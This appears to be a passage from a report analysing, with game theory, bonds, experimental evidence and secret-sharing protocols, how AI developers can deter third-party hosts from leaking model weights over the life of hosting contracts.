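This is the earlier condition V + B ≥ g, with V reduced to the expected value of renewal. It assumes that the developer traces any leak before deciding on renewal or returning the bond.

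Suppose V_R is $1 billion, roughly what a host would expect from a series of six-year contracts with a margin of $149 million a year and a 70% chance of renewal each time. With ρ at 0.7, the prospect of renewal is worth $700 million, so a $300 million bond is just enough to deter the host from taking $1 billion. A host with no chance of renewal would have to post the full $1 billion.

A host that expects to leak at the end might also leak sooner. In many repeated games, a known last round destroys cooperation from the start.

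### Why a host may wait

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, show that selfish players who repeat the game a known number of times never cooperate. Both defect in the last round, so neither has future cooperation to protect in the round before, and they defect then too, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it applies in the same way to an exchange of shares between hosts.

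A hosting contract is different because the host can sell a given model's secrecy only once, and if it leaks early, it loses margins the developer would have paid. With five years left in the running example, the host earns more by leaking now than by never leaking, but it earns even more by collecting all five margins and leaking after the last one. Its cut from the later leak is worth $590 million today, and adding the margins brings the total to $1,328 million.

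Waiting one more year brings the host a margin worth δπ today and costs it (1 − δ)g, the interest on its cut. It therefore waits if

δπ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

This is the basic honesty condition again, and it does not depend on the number of years left. In the running example, each year of waiting brings in $180 million and costs $100 million, so the host leaks once, at the end of the contract. A margin that would keep the host honest forever under an open-ended contract only delays the leak under a fixed one. The delay has some value to the developer because the weights will be older by then, but the model's ageing can also give the host a reason to leak sooner.

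When detection is slow, a host waits less time before leaking, because it can expect to keep collecting margins for a while afterward. The next table extends the same calculation to detection rates below 1, for a host with no bond and no prospect of renewal.

| Detection rate per year | Years left on the contract when the host leaks |
| --- | --- |
| 1.00 | None |
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.13 | 10 |
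| 0.10 | Any number: it leaks at once |

For example, at a detection rate of 0.2, a host with four years left would put too little of its remaining income at risk by leaking to justify waiting another year. These results come from the report's earlier formulas, not from a published study of hosts.

### Why hosts might not wait

A host may also leak early because it fears that others will leak first. Suppose all three contracts in a 2-of-3 scheme end on the same day, and any two hosts can sell the weights for $2.0 billion. A second sale would bring in nothing, and the developer dismisses all three hosts as soon as it discovers a leak. If everyone expects a leak on the last day, each host has a two-in-three chance of being in the pair that leaks, so its expected cut is $667 million.

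A year earlier, two hosts that leak at once get $1 billion each. If they wait, each expects a $200 million margin and a $667 million share of the proceeds next year, together worth $780 million today, so they leak. Hosts that foresee this make the same comparison a year before that, and the leak moves back to the first year of the contract, as defection does in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. The margin would have to be $444 million a year to stop the race to leak.

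The measures that prevent a panic among hosts also slow this race. In a 3 of 3 scheme, no host has to hurry. If the developer dismisses only the two hosts that leaked, the same figures imply that hosts would not leak until five years were left on the contract.

The developer can also start the unravelling. Klein and Leffler describe how this happens in markets for ordinary goods. If buyers know when a firm will close, they know that no price can keep it honest in its last period, so they pay only for the lowest quality. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, so buyers stop paying for high quality in that period too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so buyers never pay for high quality.

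A developer that negotiates the price every year could behave the same way. If the developer believes the host will leak in the final year however much it is paid, it has no reason to pay a margin that year, and the host then has no reason to be honest the year before. A contract that fixes the margin in advance prevents this, because the developer can't lower the price as it loses trust in the host. Long commitments have this advantage, even though they make it harder to stop paying a host suspected of leaking.

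Cooperation therefore seems most likely to unravel completely when prices are set yearly, or when more hosts want to join a leak than are needed. If margins are fixed, tracing is good and hosts don't compete to join a leak, the danger is concentrated at the end of the contract.

### Escapes in theory

Backward induction works only if everyone can identify the last round. Klein and Leffler point out that a high enough price may still keep a firm honest if buyers know only that firms don't last forever and can't name a date by which that firm will have closed. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* contains the stronger result that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

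An uncertain end doesn't always sustain cooperation, though. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the chance of another round falls over time towards one half. Each player gets 2 a round when both cooperate. If a player gets 4 for cheating a cooperative partner, players who are patient enough at the start can cooperate. If the cheater gets 5, they never do, even though the game has no fixed end.

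A host could be in a similar position if the developer is gradually building its own data centres. In the running example, the host needs a discount factor of at least 0.833 to stay honest. If its discount factor is drifting down towards 0.8, it will leak eventually, although nobody has set a date. With a fixed margin, it will wait to leak until the factor falls below 0.833.

The uncertainty also disappears when either side gives notice, because the host then knows which payment will be its last. That is another reason to take back the host's share at that point.

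A fixed end can be harmless if the players have more than one stable way to finish. Benoit and Krishna prove in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end can sustain almost any average outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Their 1998 paper states the condition as each player having two different equilibrium payoffs in a single round. The players can then agree to finish with a better equilibrium if everyone has kept to the plan, and otherwise with one that is worse for whoever broke it. Since both are equilibria, no player gains by departing from the plan, even in the last round. Smith shows exactly when such a result holds in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (1995). It is enough for one player to start with two equilibrium payoffs, if these can be used to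 give the next player a choice of payoffs, and so on through all the players.

The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so this solution doesn't work there. It could work for a developer and a host that plan to launch a joint product after the hosting contract ends. If the product succeeds only when both invest, then both investing and neither investing are equilibria. A host that expects to earn $1 billion from the product has as much to lose as if it had posted a $1 billion bond.

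This plan is weak because the developer would also lose money by abandoning the product. After a leak, the host could propose that they continue anyway, and the developer might agree. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, acknowledge that renegotiation can undermine equilibria of this sort. A bond is more reliable, since the developer doesn't harm itself by claiming it.

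The 1998 paper treats every repeated game as a fixed number of rounds followed by an "end-game", and shows that players can cooperate if their threats against one another in the end-game are severe enough. In hosting, that threat is B + ρV_R.

Kreps and colleagues found that cooperation can also survive when a player is unsure of the other's character. Suppose one player thinks there is a small chance that the other always plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. A selfish player then gains by imitating tit for tat, because its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it is selfish and end the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't rise with the length of the game.

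That ceiling can be high. Suppose each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who cheats a cooperator scores 1.5 and the cheated player scores -1. If the chance of facing a tit-for-tat player is 10%, their formula guarantees cooperation only while more than 73 rounds remain. The researchers note that their limits are loose, and that players may in practice cooperate for much longer. Still, a six-year contract with yearly decisions has only six rounds, so the formula does not guarantee cooperation in any of them.

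The same idea could explain why a dishonest host behaves well for years. It imitates a host that would never leak, but has no reason to continue after the last payment. Two players who cooperate in 18 rounds out of 20 gain most of the benefit of cooperation, but a developer loses its weights even if its hosts are honest for 18 years out of 20.

### What people do in experiments

Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared fixed and random endings. He had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas on computers for money, and they earned $18.94 on average. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds. He matched the two kinds of game by expected length. For example, a game with a three-in-four chance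 of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so he paired it with a fixed four-round game. Players met a new partner in each game.

The table gives the percentage who cooperated, leaving out the first three games of each type, when the players were still learning.

| Round | Random ending, 3/4 chance of continuing | Fixed ending after four rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
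| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

In the last round of the fixed-length game, players cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. They also cooperated less in the first round than players who faced a random ending, so some of them seem to have anticipated the end. Some cooperation remained, though backward induction predicts none.

Dal Bó also tested whether small changes in the payoffs mattered, using two versions of the game with a one-in-two chance of continuing. The trigger-strategy formula that gives the honesty condition for hosts requires a chance of at least 0.54 for cooperation in one version and 0.45 in the other. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. Cooperation was more common where the formula allows it, but still far from universal. Likewise, a margin that satisfies the honesty condition makes honest hosting possible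 but does not guarantee it.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether people defect sooner as they gain experience. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) re-analysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University. Students in the new experiment played games of four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder. Each student played 20 or 30 games with changing partners and earned between $12.29 and $34.70.

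In the eight-round game with the easier payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose to almost 90% with experience, while cooperation in the last rounds fell. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to a change in strategy. At first many people switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Later most cooperated until a round they had chosen, or until their partner defected, and defected from then on. The best reply to someone who plans to defect in round seven is to defect in round six, so cooperation gradually broke down earlier. Among pairs who got past the first round, the most common round for breakdown came one round earlier for every ten games played.

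In the four-round game with the harder payoffs, cooperation in the first round soon fell to about 20%. The number of rounds mattered less than what players could gain by cooperating. When the researchers chose payoffs that made cooperation equally attractive in a short and a long game, first-round cooperation was about the same in both.

To see what would happen with more practice, they fitted a learning model to each student and simulated further games. With eight rounds and the easier payoffs, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after many games, though slowly declining. When the simulated students from that game faced the harder payoffs instead, first-round cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

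The evidence on doubt about types is mixed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: Experimental Evidence*, tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues and concluded that it predicted behaviour well. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, cooperation broke down only slightly faster.

These experiments make it plausible that hosts would behave well early in a contract and become dangerous near its end, but they can't show how close to the end the danger would begin. The students risked a few dollars on a legal choice that their partner saw at once, while a host would be risking a criminal investigation for a billion dollars. A firm with lawyers and financial analysts might work out the last-period problem before it signs, rather than learning it over 30 games. But a firm also has a reputation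 that outlasts any one contract, and its employees may refuse to commit a crime. The students could also return to cooperation after a defection, which nobody can do after a leak.

### Bonds and deferred pay

Economists first studied bonds as a way to keep employees honest. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government could stop officials from taking bribes. They proposed paying officials enough that they would lose more by being caught than they would gain from a bribe, and recovering the expense by charging an entrance fee for the job.

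Employers rarely charge such fees, but they can get a similar effect by paying less at first and more later. In 1979, the economist Edward Lazear used this idea to explain why pay often rises faster than productivity over a career. In Lang's summary, workers in effect post a bond by accepting low initial wages, get it back as higher wages later, and forfeit it if the employer catches them shirking.

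Akerlof and Katz (1989) show in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* that deferred pay isn't a perfect substitute for a bond. They treat withheld wages as a trust fund that the worker loses on dismissal. To deter shirking, the fund must be at least as large as the gain from shirking divided by the chance of being caught. A worker who earns no more than the going rate over a whole career starts with an empty fund and will shirk until it has grown large enough.

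Deferred pay suits hosts better because their future margins protect the weights early in the contract, while the fund is small. The next table shows the bond, in millions of dollars, that a host needs in the last years of a contract with a $200 million margin if the host has a 70% chance of a renewal worth $1 billion.

| Years left | Remaining margins | Expected from renewal | Bond needed to deter a $1 billion cut |
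| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 619 | 459 | 0 |
| 3 | 488 | 510 | 2 |
| 2 | 342 | 567 | 91 |
| 1 | 180 | 630 | 190 |
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 300 |

If the developer waited until the final year to ask for a $300 million bond, the host would leak before posting it, because with one year left and no bond it has only $810 million to lose. The developer could instead hold back about $90 million from each of the last three years' margins. With interest at the host's discount rate, the withheld money would cover the last three amounts in the table, leaving only the $2 million gap in the year before those.

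The cost of the bond depends on who posts it. At Budish's estimate of less than 1% a year, a $300 million bond would cost under $3 million a year. But a host that borrows at 15%, the rate implied by the yield on CoreWeave's debt in October 2026, and earns 5.3% on the deposit would lose $29 million a year. Lang argues that if workers' bonds cost nothing, employers could rely on large ones and would not need to watch for shirking. Since employers do watch, these bonds are probably expensive.

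The developer must also hold the bond past the end of the contract. If the developer returned it on the last day, a host could leak afterward and lose only its chance of renewal. Suppose a host has no chance of renewal, the detection rate is 0.2, and the bond earns interest at the host's discount rate.

| How long the developer can claim the bond after a leak | Chance of tracing the leak in time | Bond needed to deter a $1 billion cut |
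| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 20% | $5.0 billion |
| 5 years | 67% | $1.5 billion |
| 10 years | 89% | $1.1 billion |

This applies Akerlof and Katz's rule (the gain divided by the chance of being caught) to a single leak. A host with weak credit may be unable to tie up $1.5 billion for five years after its contract income stops. The developer would then have to rely on renewal or give that host less sensitive work.

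Akerlof and Katz also suggest giving new workers jobs that are easy to monitor until their trust funds have built up. A developer could start a new host on work that involves no secret weights, and withhold part of its pay during that time.

### Who decides that the host has leaked

A bond deters a leak only if the host expects to lose the bond for leaking, so someone has to decide whether a leak took place and who was responsible. MacLeod explains that if the contract treats the bond as agreed damages, a court will ask whether there was a breach and whether the agreed sum is reasonable. A $300 million bond looks modest beside the harm a leak could do to a large developer, so whether there was a breach is probably the harder question.

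MacLeod contrasts this with a contract that sets a different price for each outcome. In his example, a buyer of fruit agrees to pay one price if it arrives in good condition and a lower one if it doesn't. Delivering bad fruit then doesn't break the contract, and the only possible breach is failing to pay the right price. A developer could likewise promise a final fee of $300 million, payable five years after the contract ends if a named investigator has not attributed a leak to the host. A dispute would then be about the investigator's finding instead of the size of the damages. But the host would still need a way to challenge a careless or biased investigator.

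The developer may also be tempted to allege a leak that never happened. Akerlof and Katz assume that employers are honest and never dismiss a worker who hasn't shirked. They cite Hutchens (1986), who shows that workers' fear of losing delayed pay through unfair dismissal makes employment more costly to arrange. A developer that has already decided not to renew could gain $300 million from a false allegation and has little to lose by quarrelling with the host.

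The developer's other hosts can deter it from seizing a bond unfairly. Suppose it has four, and each would demand an extra $10 million a year after seeing it do so. At a discount factor of 0.9, the higher prices would cost it $360 million, more than the bond is worth. If the developer accused a host publicly, customers and investors would also learn that someone else might have the weights. But a developer about to move all its models to its own data centres has a last-period problem too, because it no longer cares what hosts think of it.

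Sending forfeited bonds to a charity, as with deferred margins, would remove the temptation, but the developer would then get no compensation for a real leak. Even $300 million, though, might cover only a small part of its losses.

The contract should also limit how long the developer can wait to act on evidence against a host. In Akerlof and Katz's model, an employer that could hide its knowledge of a worker's shirking would do best to dismiss the worker just before retirement, when the forfeited pay is largest. A developer could likewise delay its claim until the withheld margins are largest. Requiring it to make any claim within, say, 90 days of finding the evidence would prevent this and give honest hosts a better chance of defending themselves while records still exist.

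### Overlapping contracts and early renewal

The developer can reduce the bond by staggering a host's contracts so that they don't all expire at once. With six-year contracts, a margin of $200 million a year and a 70% chance of renewal, a host has $940 million at stake on the last day, which is less than a $1 billion cut. Suppose the developer instead splits the work into two contracts that start three years apart, each with a margin of $100 million a year, and reserves the right to end both if it traces a leak to the host. When one contract expires, the other still has three years to run, and the host has $1,057 million at stake. The developer pays the same total margin and no longer needs a bond.

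This works only while the host expects both contracts to continue. If the developer declines to renew the first, the host has only the second, which is worth $587 million including the chance of renewal. The developer would then need a bond of more than $400 million, just after the host has learned that it is losing favour.

Staggering the hosts' contracts also helps, because a leak needs t hosts. In a 2 of 3 scheme, if all three six-year contracts end together, any pair has $1.88 billion at stake on the last day and would leak for $2.0 billion. If the contracts end two years apart, every pair always has at least $2.04 billion at stake, because a host near the end of its contract has to find a partner that isn't. Staggering also makes it easier to replace one host at a time.

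Benoît and Krishna's 1998 paper covers a similar case, in which every player eventually leaves but the players' lifetimes overlap. Those who remain can reward a departing player for having behaved well, so each player has something to lose until near the end of its time in the game, and cooperation can continue. In hosting, the developer stays and rewards the departing host by returning its bond.

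Early renewal keeps a host from reaching the last years of its contract. If the developer decides whether to renew two years before the contract expires, a host with a 70% chance of renewal has $1,103 million at stake just before the decision, compared with $940 million if the decision comes on the last day. Once the developer renews, the host has eight years of margins ahead.

The difficulty arises in the other 30% of cases, when a host learns of a refusal two years early. It then has only $342 million in margins left to lose, and two years to look for partners. The developer must either hold a bond of at least $658 million before it announces the refusal, or take the host off secret work on the day it announces the refusal and pay it the remaining margins for ordinary computing.

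## Obsolete models and leftover shares

So far the cut g has stayed at $1 billion however old the model is. In practice, both the weights and the business of hosting them lose value as better and cheaper models come out. Whether a host becomes safer with time depends on which loses value faster.

### The leak payoff and the margin both shrink

Suppose one host's cut of a leak starts at g₀ when the model is launched and falls at a steady rate λ, while its margin from the model starts at π₀ and falls at a rate μ. When the model is s years old, the cut is g₀e^(−λs). If hosting has no end date, the host's future margins are worth

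V(s) = π₀e^(−μs)/(r + μ)

Here r is the discount rate in continuous time, which is 0.105 for a discount factor of 0.9. A shrinking margin has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so μ is added to r. The formula is ordinary discounting applied to hosts, not a published result about them. Dividing V(s) by the cut gives

[π₀/(g₀(r + μ))] × e^((λ − μ)s)

The host stays honest while this ratio is at least 1. If λ is larger than μ, the ratio rises as the model ages, so the host is most tempted to cheat at launch. If μ is larger, the ratio falls and the temptation grows as the model ages.

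In the running example, suppose the value of the weights falls 13-fold a year (λ = ln 13, or 2.56) and the margin halves every year (μ = ln 2, or 0.69). The host's future margins at launch are then worth $200 million / 0.799, or $250 million. They would be worth $1.9 billion if the margin never fell. (The earlier figure of $1.8 billion assumed yearly payments, the next of them a year away.)

| Age of the model | Host's cut of a leak | Future margins | Shortfall |
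| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | $1,000 million | $250 million | $750 million |
| 3 months | $527 million | $211 million | $316 million |
| 6 months | $277 million | $177 million | $100 million |
| 9 months | $146 million | $149 million | None |
| 12 months | $77 million | $125 million | None |
| 24 months | $6 million | $63 million | None |

Leaking is profitable for the host only for about the first nine months. The host has no reason to wait, because in the first month its cut from leaking shrinks by $192 million while its margin brings in about $16 million. The lack of incentive to leak later therefore helps only if a bond or other business with the developer covers the early shortfall. To deter a leak at launch with this model's margin alone, the developer would have to pay a starting margin of $799 million a year.

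Slow detection does more damage when the margin is shrinking, because the host has already collected most of the money by the time anyone traces the leak. At a detection rate of 0.1 a year, the host has only $29 million at risk at launch, and leaking is profitable for almost two years.

In the opposite case, a model loses its value to customers faster than it loses its value to thieves. Suppose a host's cut is $150 million at launch and falls by 20% a year, perhaps because the buyer is a government that wants the weights for something newer models don't do better. The margin again starts at $200 million and halves every year. The host is honest at launch, but after about 13 months its cut is worth more than its remaining margins. It would do best to keep collecting margins until the model is about three years old, then leak.

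### How fast do weights lose their value?

The 13-fold figure comes from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

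Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 2.1-fold. The table shows what each rate would mean for the host in the running example if its margin halves every year.

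| Yearly fall in the value of the weights | How long leaking pays |
| --- | --- |
| 75-fold | 5 months |
| 13-fold | 9 months |
| 4.7-fold | 19 months |
| 3.2-fold | 35 months |
| 2.1-fold | 38 years |

In the last row, the cut and the margin shrink at almost the same rate, so time hardly helps. If the rate instead slowed steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, leaking would be profitable for about five months.

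All of these figures are stand-ins for λ, because they measure the cost of reaching a given performance, not what anyone would pay for stolen weights. A buyer pays for the advantage over its next-best option, and that advantage can disappear. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 needed 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science test in January 2025, and that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Even if running a stolen copy of o3 cost a tenth of the earlier figure, it would cost 75 times as much per question as using Luna, so nobody would steal o3 for that kind of work now.

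Benchmarks can also mislead in the other direction. Roodman and Bye call them an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu found that the price of completing a task had stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens per task. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have been in the training data changed Zhu's index by 0.49 log points a year, a large correction to a figure of 0.73.

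How fast the margin declines is just as uncertain. Zhu found that the posted price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. If the host's margin fell that slowly, its future margins at launch would be worth $974 million, and leaking would stop being profitable within four days. But the margin also depends on how many customers keep using the model. Customers tend to move to newer models, so an annual halving seems more realistic than a 10% decline.

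### How soon open models catch up

For many buyers, the best alternative to stolen weights is a free open-weight model, so the time open models take to catch up with proprietary ones is a more direct guide to how long a leak stays valuable. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day a public proprietary model first matched its score to the day the open model came out.

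| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag grows again until the next open release. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

Epoch AI gets a similar result with its own index, on which open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, so open models haven't been steadily closing the gap. Open models are further behind in hacking ability, which a government might care about more. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind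 on cyber* puts a newer model, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of that range.

These lags suggest another model of the leak payoff, in which stolen weights bring in a constant amount each month until an open model catches up, and nothing afterwards. Suppose weights stolen at launch would bring in $1 billion in total. In the running example, leaking then stays profitable for about three months after launch if the lag is four months, and for just under six if the lag is seven. Both periods are shorter than the nine months that the 13-fold rate gives, although an unreleased model has a longer lead.

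### Retirement dates

Developers stop selling old models, which ends the margin altogether. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's equivalent page list the dates. Times in the table start from the date in each version's name, which may be slightly earlier than the release.

| Model | Version date | Retirement | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
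| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 |

If the model retires at age T, the host's future margins are worth

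V(s) = π₀e^(−μs)(1 − e^(−(r + μ)(T − s)))/(r + μ)

In the running example, if the model is retired after two years, leaking pays for the first 13 months instead of the first nine, because the host expects no income after retirement. Leaking pays again in the last nine weeks, when the host has little margin left to earn. This late incentive is a minor problem because the host's cut is by then worth less than $10 million, and a $6 million bond would be enough to remove it.

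An earlier retirement date widens the two windows until they meet. If the model retires before about 22 months, leaking pays throughout its life. Most of the 2025 models in the table retired sooner than that. With a 15-month life, the host's remaining margins are never worth more than about a third of its cut. The income from hosting one model is therefore a poor safeguard for that model's weights.

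The dates are not always final. Google and Amazon set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate, and OpenAI may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A host can earn a little from an old model for longer than the table implies, but probably not enough to change the result.

### Hosting the next model

A host that leaks an old model also loses its chance to host the new one. Suppose the developer replaces its model every 15 months, the same host always gets the successor, and each model's margin again starts at $200 million a year and halves every year. One model's margins are worth $158 million at launch. The whole series is worth

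$158 million / (1 − e^(−0.105 × 1.25)) = $1.28 billion

A host that leaked a model would give up $1.28 billion, which is enough to deter it from taking a $1 billion cut, even on launch day. The day before the model retires, the host would give up the same amount for a cut of about $40 million. Under these assumptions, nobody would leak an obsolete model that a current host holds.

The result holds only if the host has at least a 96% chance of getting each successor, apart from the risks already in the discount factor. At 90%, the series is worth only $749 million at launch, and leaking is profitable for roughly the first six weeks of every model's life. A developer could prevent this by keeping each new model on its own machines for about eleven weeks. Six weeks would be too short because the delay also removes the hosts' best-paid weeks, leaving them less to lose. The developer probably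 also needs outside capacity most in those early weeks.

If the developer changes hosts with every model, each host stands to lose only its profit from hosting that one model, even when the model is most valuable.

### Who still wants an old model

Some people still value a model after better ones exist. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying subscribers of its chat service and to others by request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found the model's character unusually compelling. VentureBeat describes a passionate movement of users who fought to keep GPT-4o.

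Retirement could make a leak more valuable to users who still want the model, because they can no longer get it legally. But they would be poor customers for a host, because serving them openly would reveal the leak. Anthropic notes that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with the number of models. A thief would face that cost too.

A more serious buyer might want an old model for what it reveals about the current one. If the developer trained the new model starting from the old weights, or kept the same architecture, a rival could learn from the old file, and an attacker could use it to look for prompts that also defeat the new model's safeguards. Both uses are possible even if the old model is poor by current standards. A developer that reuses its weights should therefore assume a much lower λ than it would estimate from the price data.

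### Why retirement leaves the shares dangerous

Switching a model off doesn't change the shares. In the 2 of 3 example, host A's 10 and host B's 2 will still give the secret, 7, twenty years from now. By then, one host may have lost the developer's business, another may have gone bankrupt and sold its disks, and hackers may have copied a third host's share. The group condition has to hold for everyone who has a share, including former hosts, whose continuation value from hosting is zero.

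The developer does not need the hosts to store a retired model. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving its models' weights itself. So the hosts can delete their shares. The weights are safe as long as fewer than t of the n shares survive, so at least n − t + 1 hosts must delete theirs. That is two hosts in a 2 of 3 scheme, one in a 3 of 3 and four in a 2 of 5.

### Share refresh

Leftover copies are also a danger while the model is in use, because an intruder can steal one share this year and another next year. In 1995, Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung proposed proactive secret sharing as a defense. The holders periodically replace all their shares with new ones of the same secret, so an intruder must collect t shares between two replacements.

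The trick is to add a random line that passes through zero. In the earlier example the shares lie on the line 7 + 3x, modulo 11, so that A, B and C hold 10, 2 and 5. They refresh them in four steps:

1. Each host picks a random slope. Say A picks 1, B picks 5 and C picks 9.
2. Each host sends every host the height of its own line at that host's position. A's line, for instance, has heights 1, 2 and 3.
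3. Each host adds up the three heights it has. The slopes add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11, so the totals are 4 for A, 8 for B and 1 for C.
4. Each host adds its total to its old share and deletes everything except the result. The new shares are 3, 10 and 6.

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7x, which has the same secret, 7. An intruder who has A's old share, 10, and B's new share, also 10, would draw a flat line through them and get 10 instead. For a higher threshold t, the hosts use random polynomials of degree t − 1 that are zero at x = 0.

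A host that used a line whose height at x = 0 wasn't zero would change the secret and ruin the weights, so the full protocol lets the hosts check one another's lines without seeing them. The protocol can also rebuild a host's lost share. A developer that still has the weights can do all of this more simply by sending each host an update.

To see how much refreshing helps, suppose hackers have a 10% chance each year of breaking into any one host, independently of the others. Each break-in gives them a copy of that host's current share.

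| Refresh schedule for a 2 of 3 scheme | Chance that hackers get the weights within five years |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 37% |
| Every year | 13% |
| Every month | 1.4% |

Refreshing the shares takes little traffic compared with running the model. For a model with 7 billion weights, each host would receive at least 14 gigabytes of updates. In the results that Das and colleagues reviewed, running a model of that size on shares took 2.1 gigabytes of traffic per token, so a refresh needs about as much traffic per host as seven tokens.

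The calculation assumes that the hackers lose access before the next refresh and that the hosts delete their old shares. The hosts must also delete the update messages, because anyone who has an old share and the updates can work out the new share. Backups, crash records and retired disks can contain either.

Refreshing helps against hosts only if they delete their old shares while business is good, since they then can't use those shares after business turns bad. If a host keeps its old share in case it wants to leak later, the developer depends on that host's honesty for as long as the weights have any value. Refreshing also doesn't stop t hosts from leaking today, since they hold t shares of the same age.

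### Handing over to new hosts

A developer can use the same mathematics to replace its hosts. Suppose A and B, with shares 3 and 10, hand over to D, E and F. The secret is one step back along the line from A's point, so it equals twice A's share minus B's.

A splits its share, 3, as if it were a secret, using a slope of 2, and sends 5, 7 and 9 to the new hosts, D, E and F. B splits its share, 10, using a slope of 6, and sends them 5, 0 and 6 (modulo 11). Each new host doubles the number from A and subtracts the number from B, which gives 5, 3 and 1 (modulo 11). These lie on the line 7 + 9x, so D, E and F now hold shares of 7, and nobody has seen the 7. The new group can also have a different size or threshold.

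The old shares still work after the handover, so the developer needs at least n − t + 1 of the old hosts to delete theirs. If all three hosts in a 2-of-3 scheme leave together, at least two of them must delete their shares, even though they have no future income from the developer to lose. If only host C leaves, hosts A and B, which still have future business to lose, can refresh their shares and delete the old ones. C's old share then becomes useless, whether or not C deletes it. This is a further reason to replace hosts one at a time, and to refresh the shares whenever a host leaves, is sold or comes under suspicion.

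A developer that plans to replace all its hosts should collect evidence of deletion before telling them so. If the model is still in service, the developer can refresh the shares shortly before the announcement, but the hosts will still have the latest set, so it needs a bond or a final payment that depends on deleting that set.

### Splitting a model by layers

Secret-shared weights can be refreshed quickly, but running a model on them is slow. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2025) applies the idea of incompatible old and new pieces to a model that runs at nearly normal speed. Each participant holds a block of consecutive layers, called a stage, rather than secret shares of the weights. Participants can read the weights in their own stage, and each passes its output to the participant with the next stage.

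Their main worry is an attacker who joins, copies one stage, leaves, and comes back under another name to copy the next. To prevent this, neighbouring participants keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose, for simplicity, that one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply it by 30. The first participant then doubles its number to 12 and the second halves its number to 2.5. Together they still multiply by 30, but an attacker who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it has 6 and 2.5, which multiply to only 15.

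In a real model, the participants use a large random matrix and its inverse instead of doubling and halving, and both neighbours then discard the matrix. To fit an old stage to a newer one, an attacker would need the product of all the matrices used in between. Newcomers must wait for two changes before they get a stage, because one matrix would be enough to connect two stages copied one change apart.

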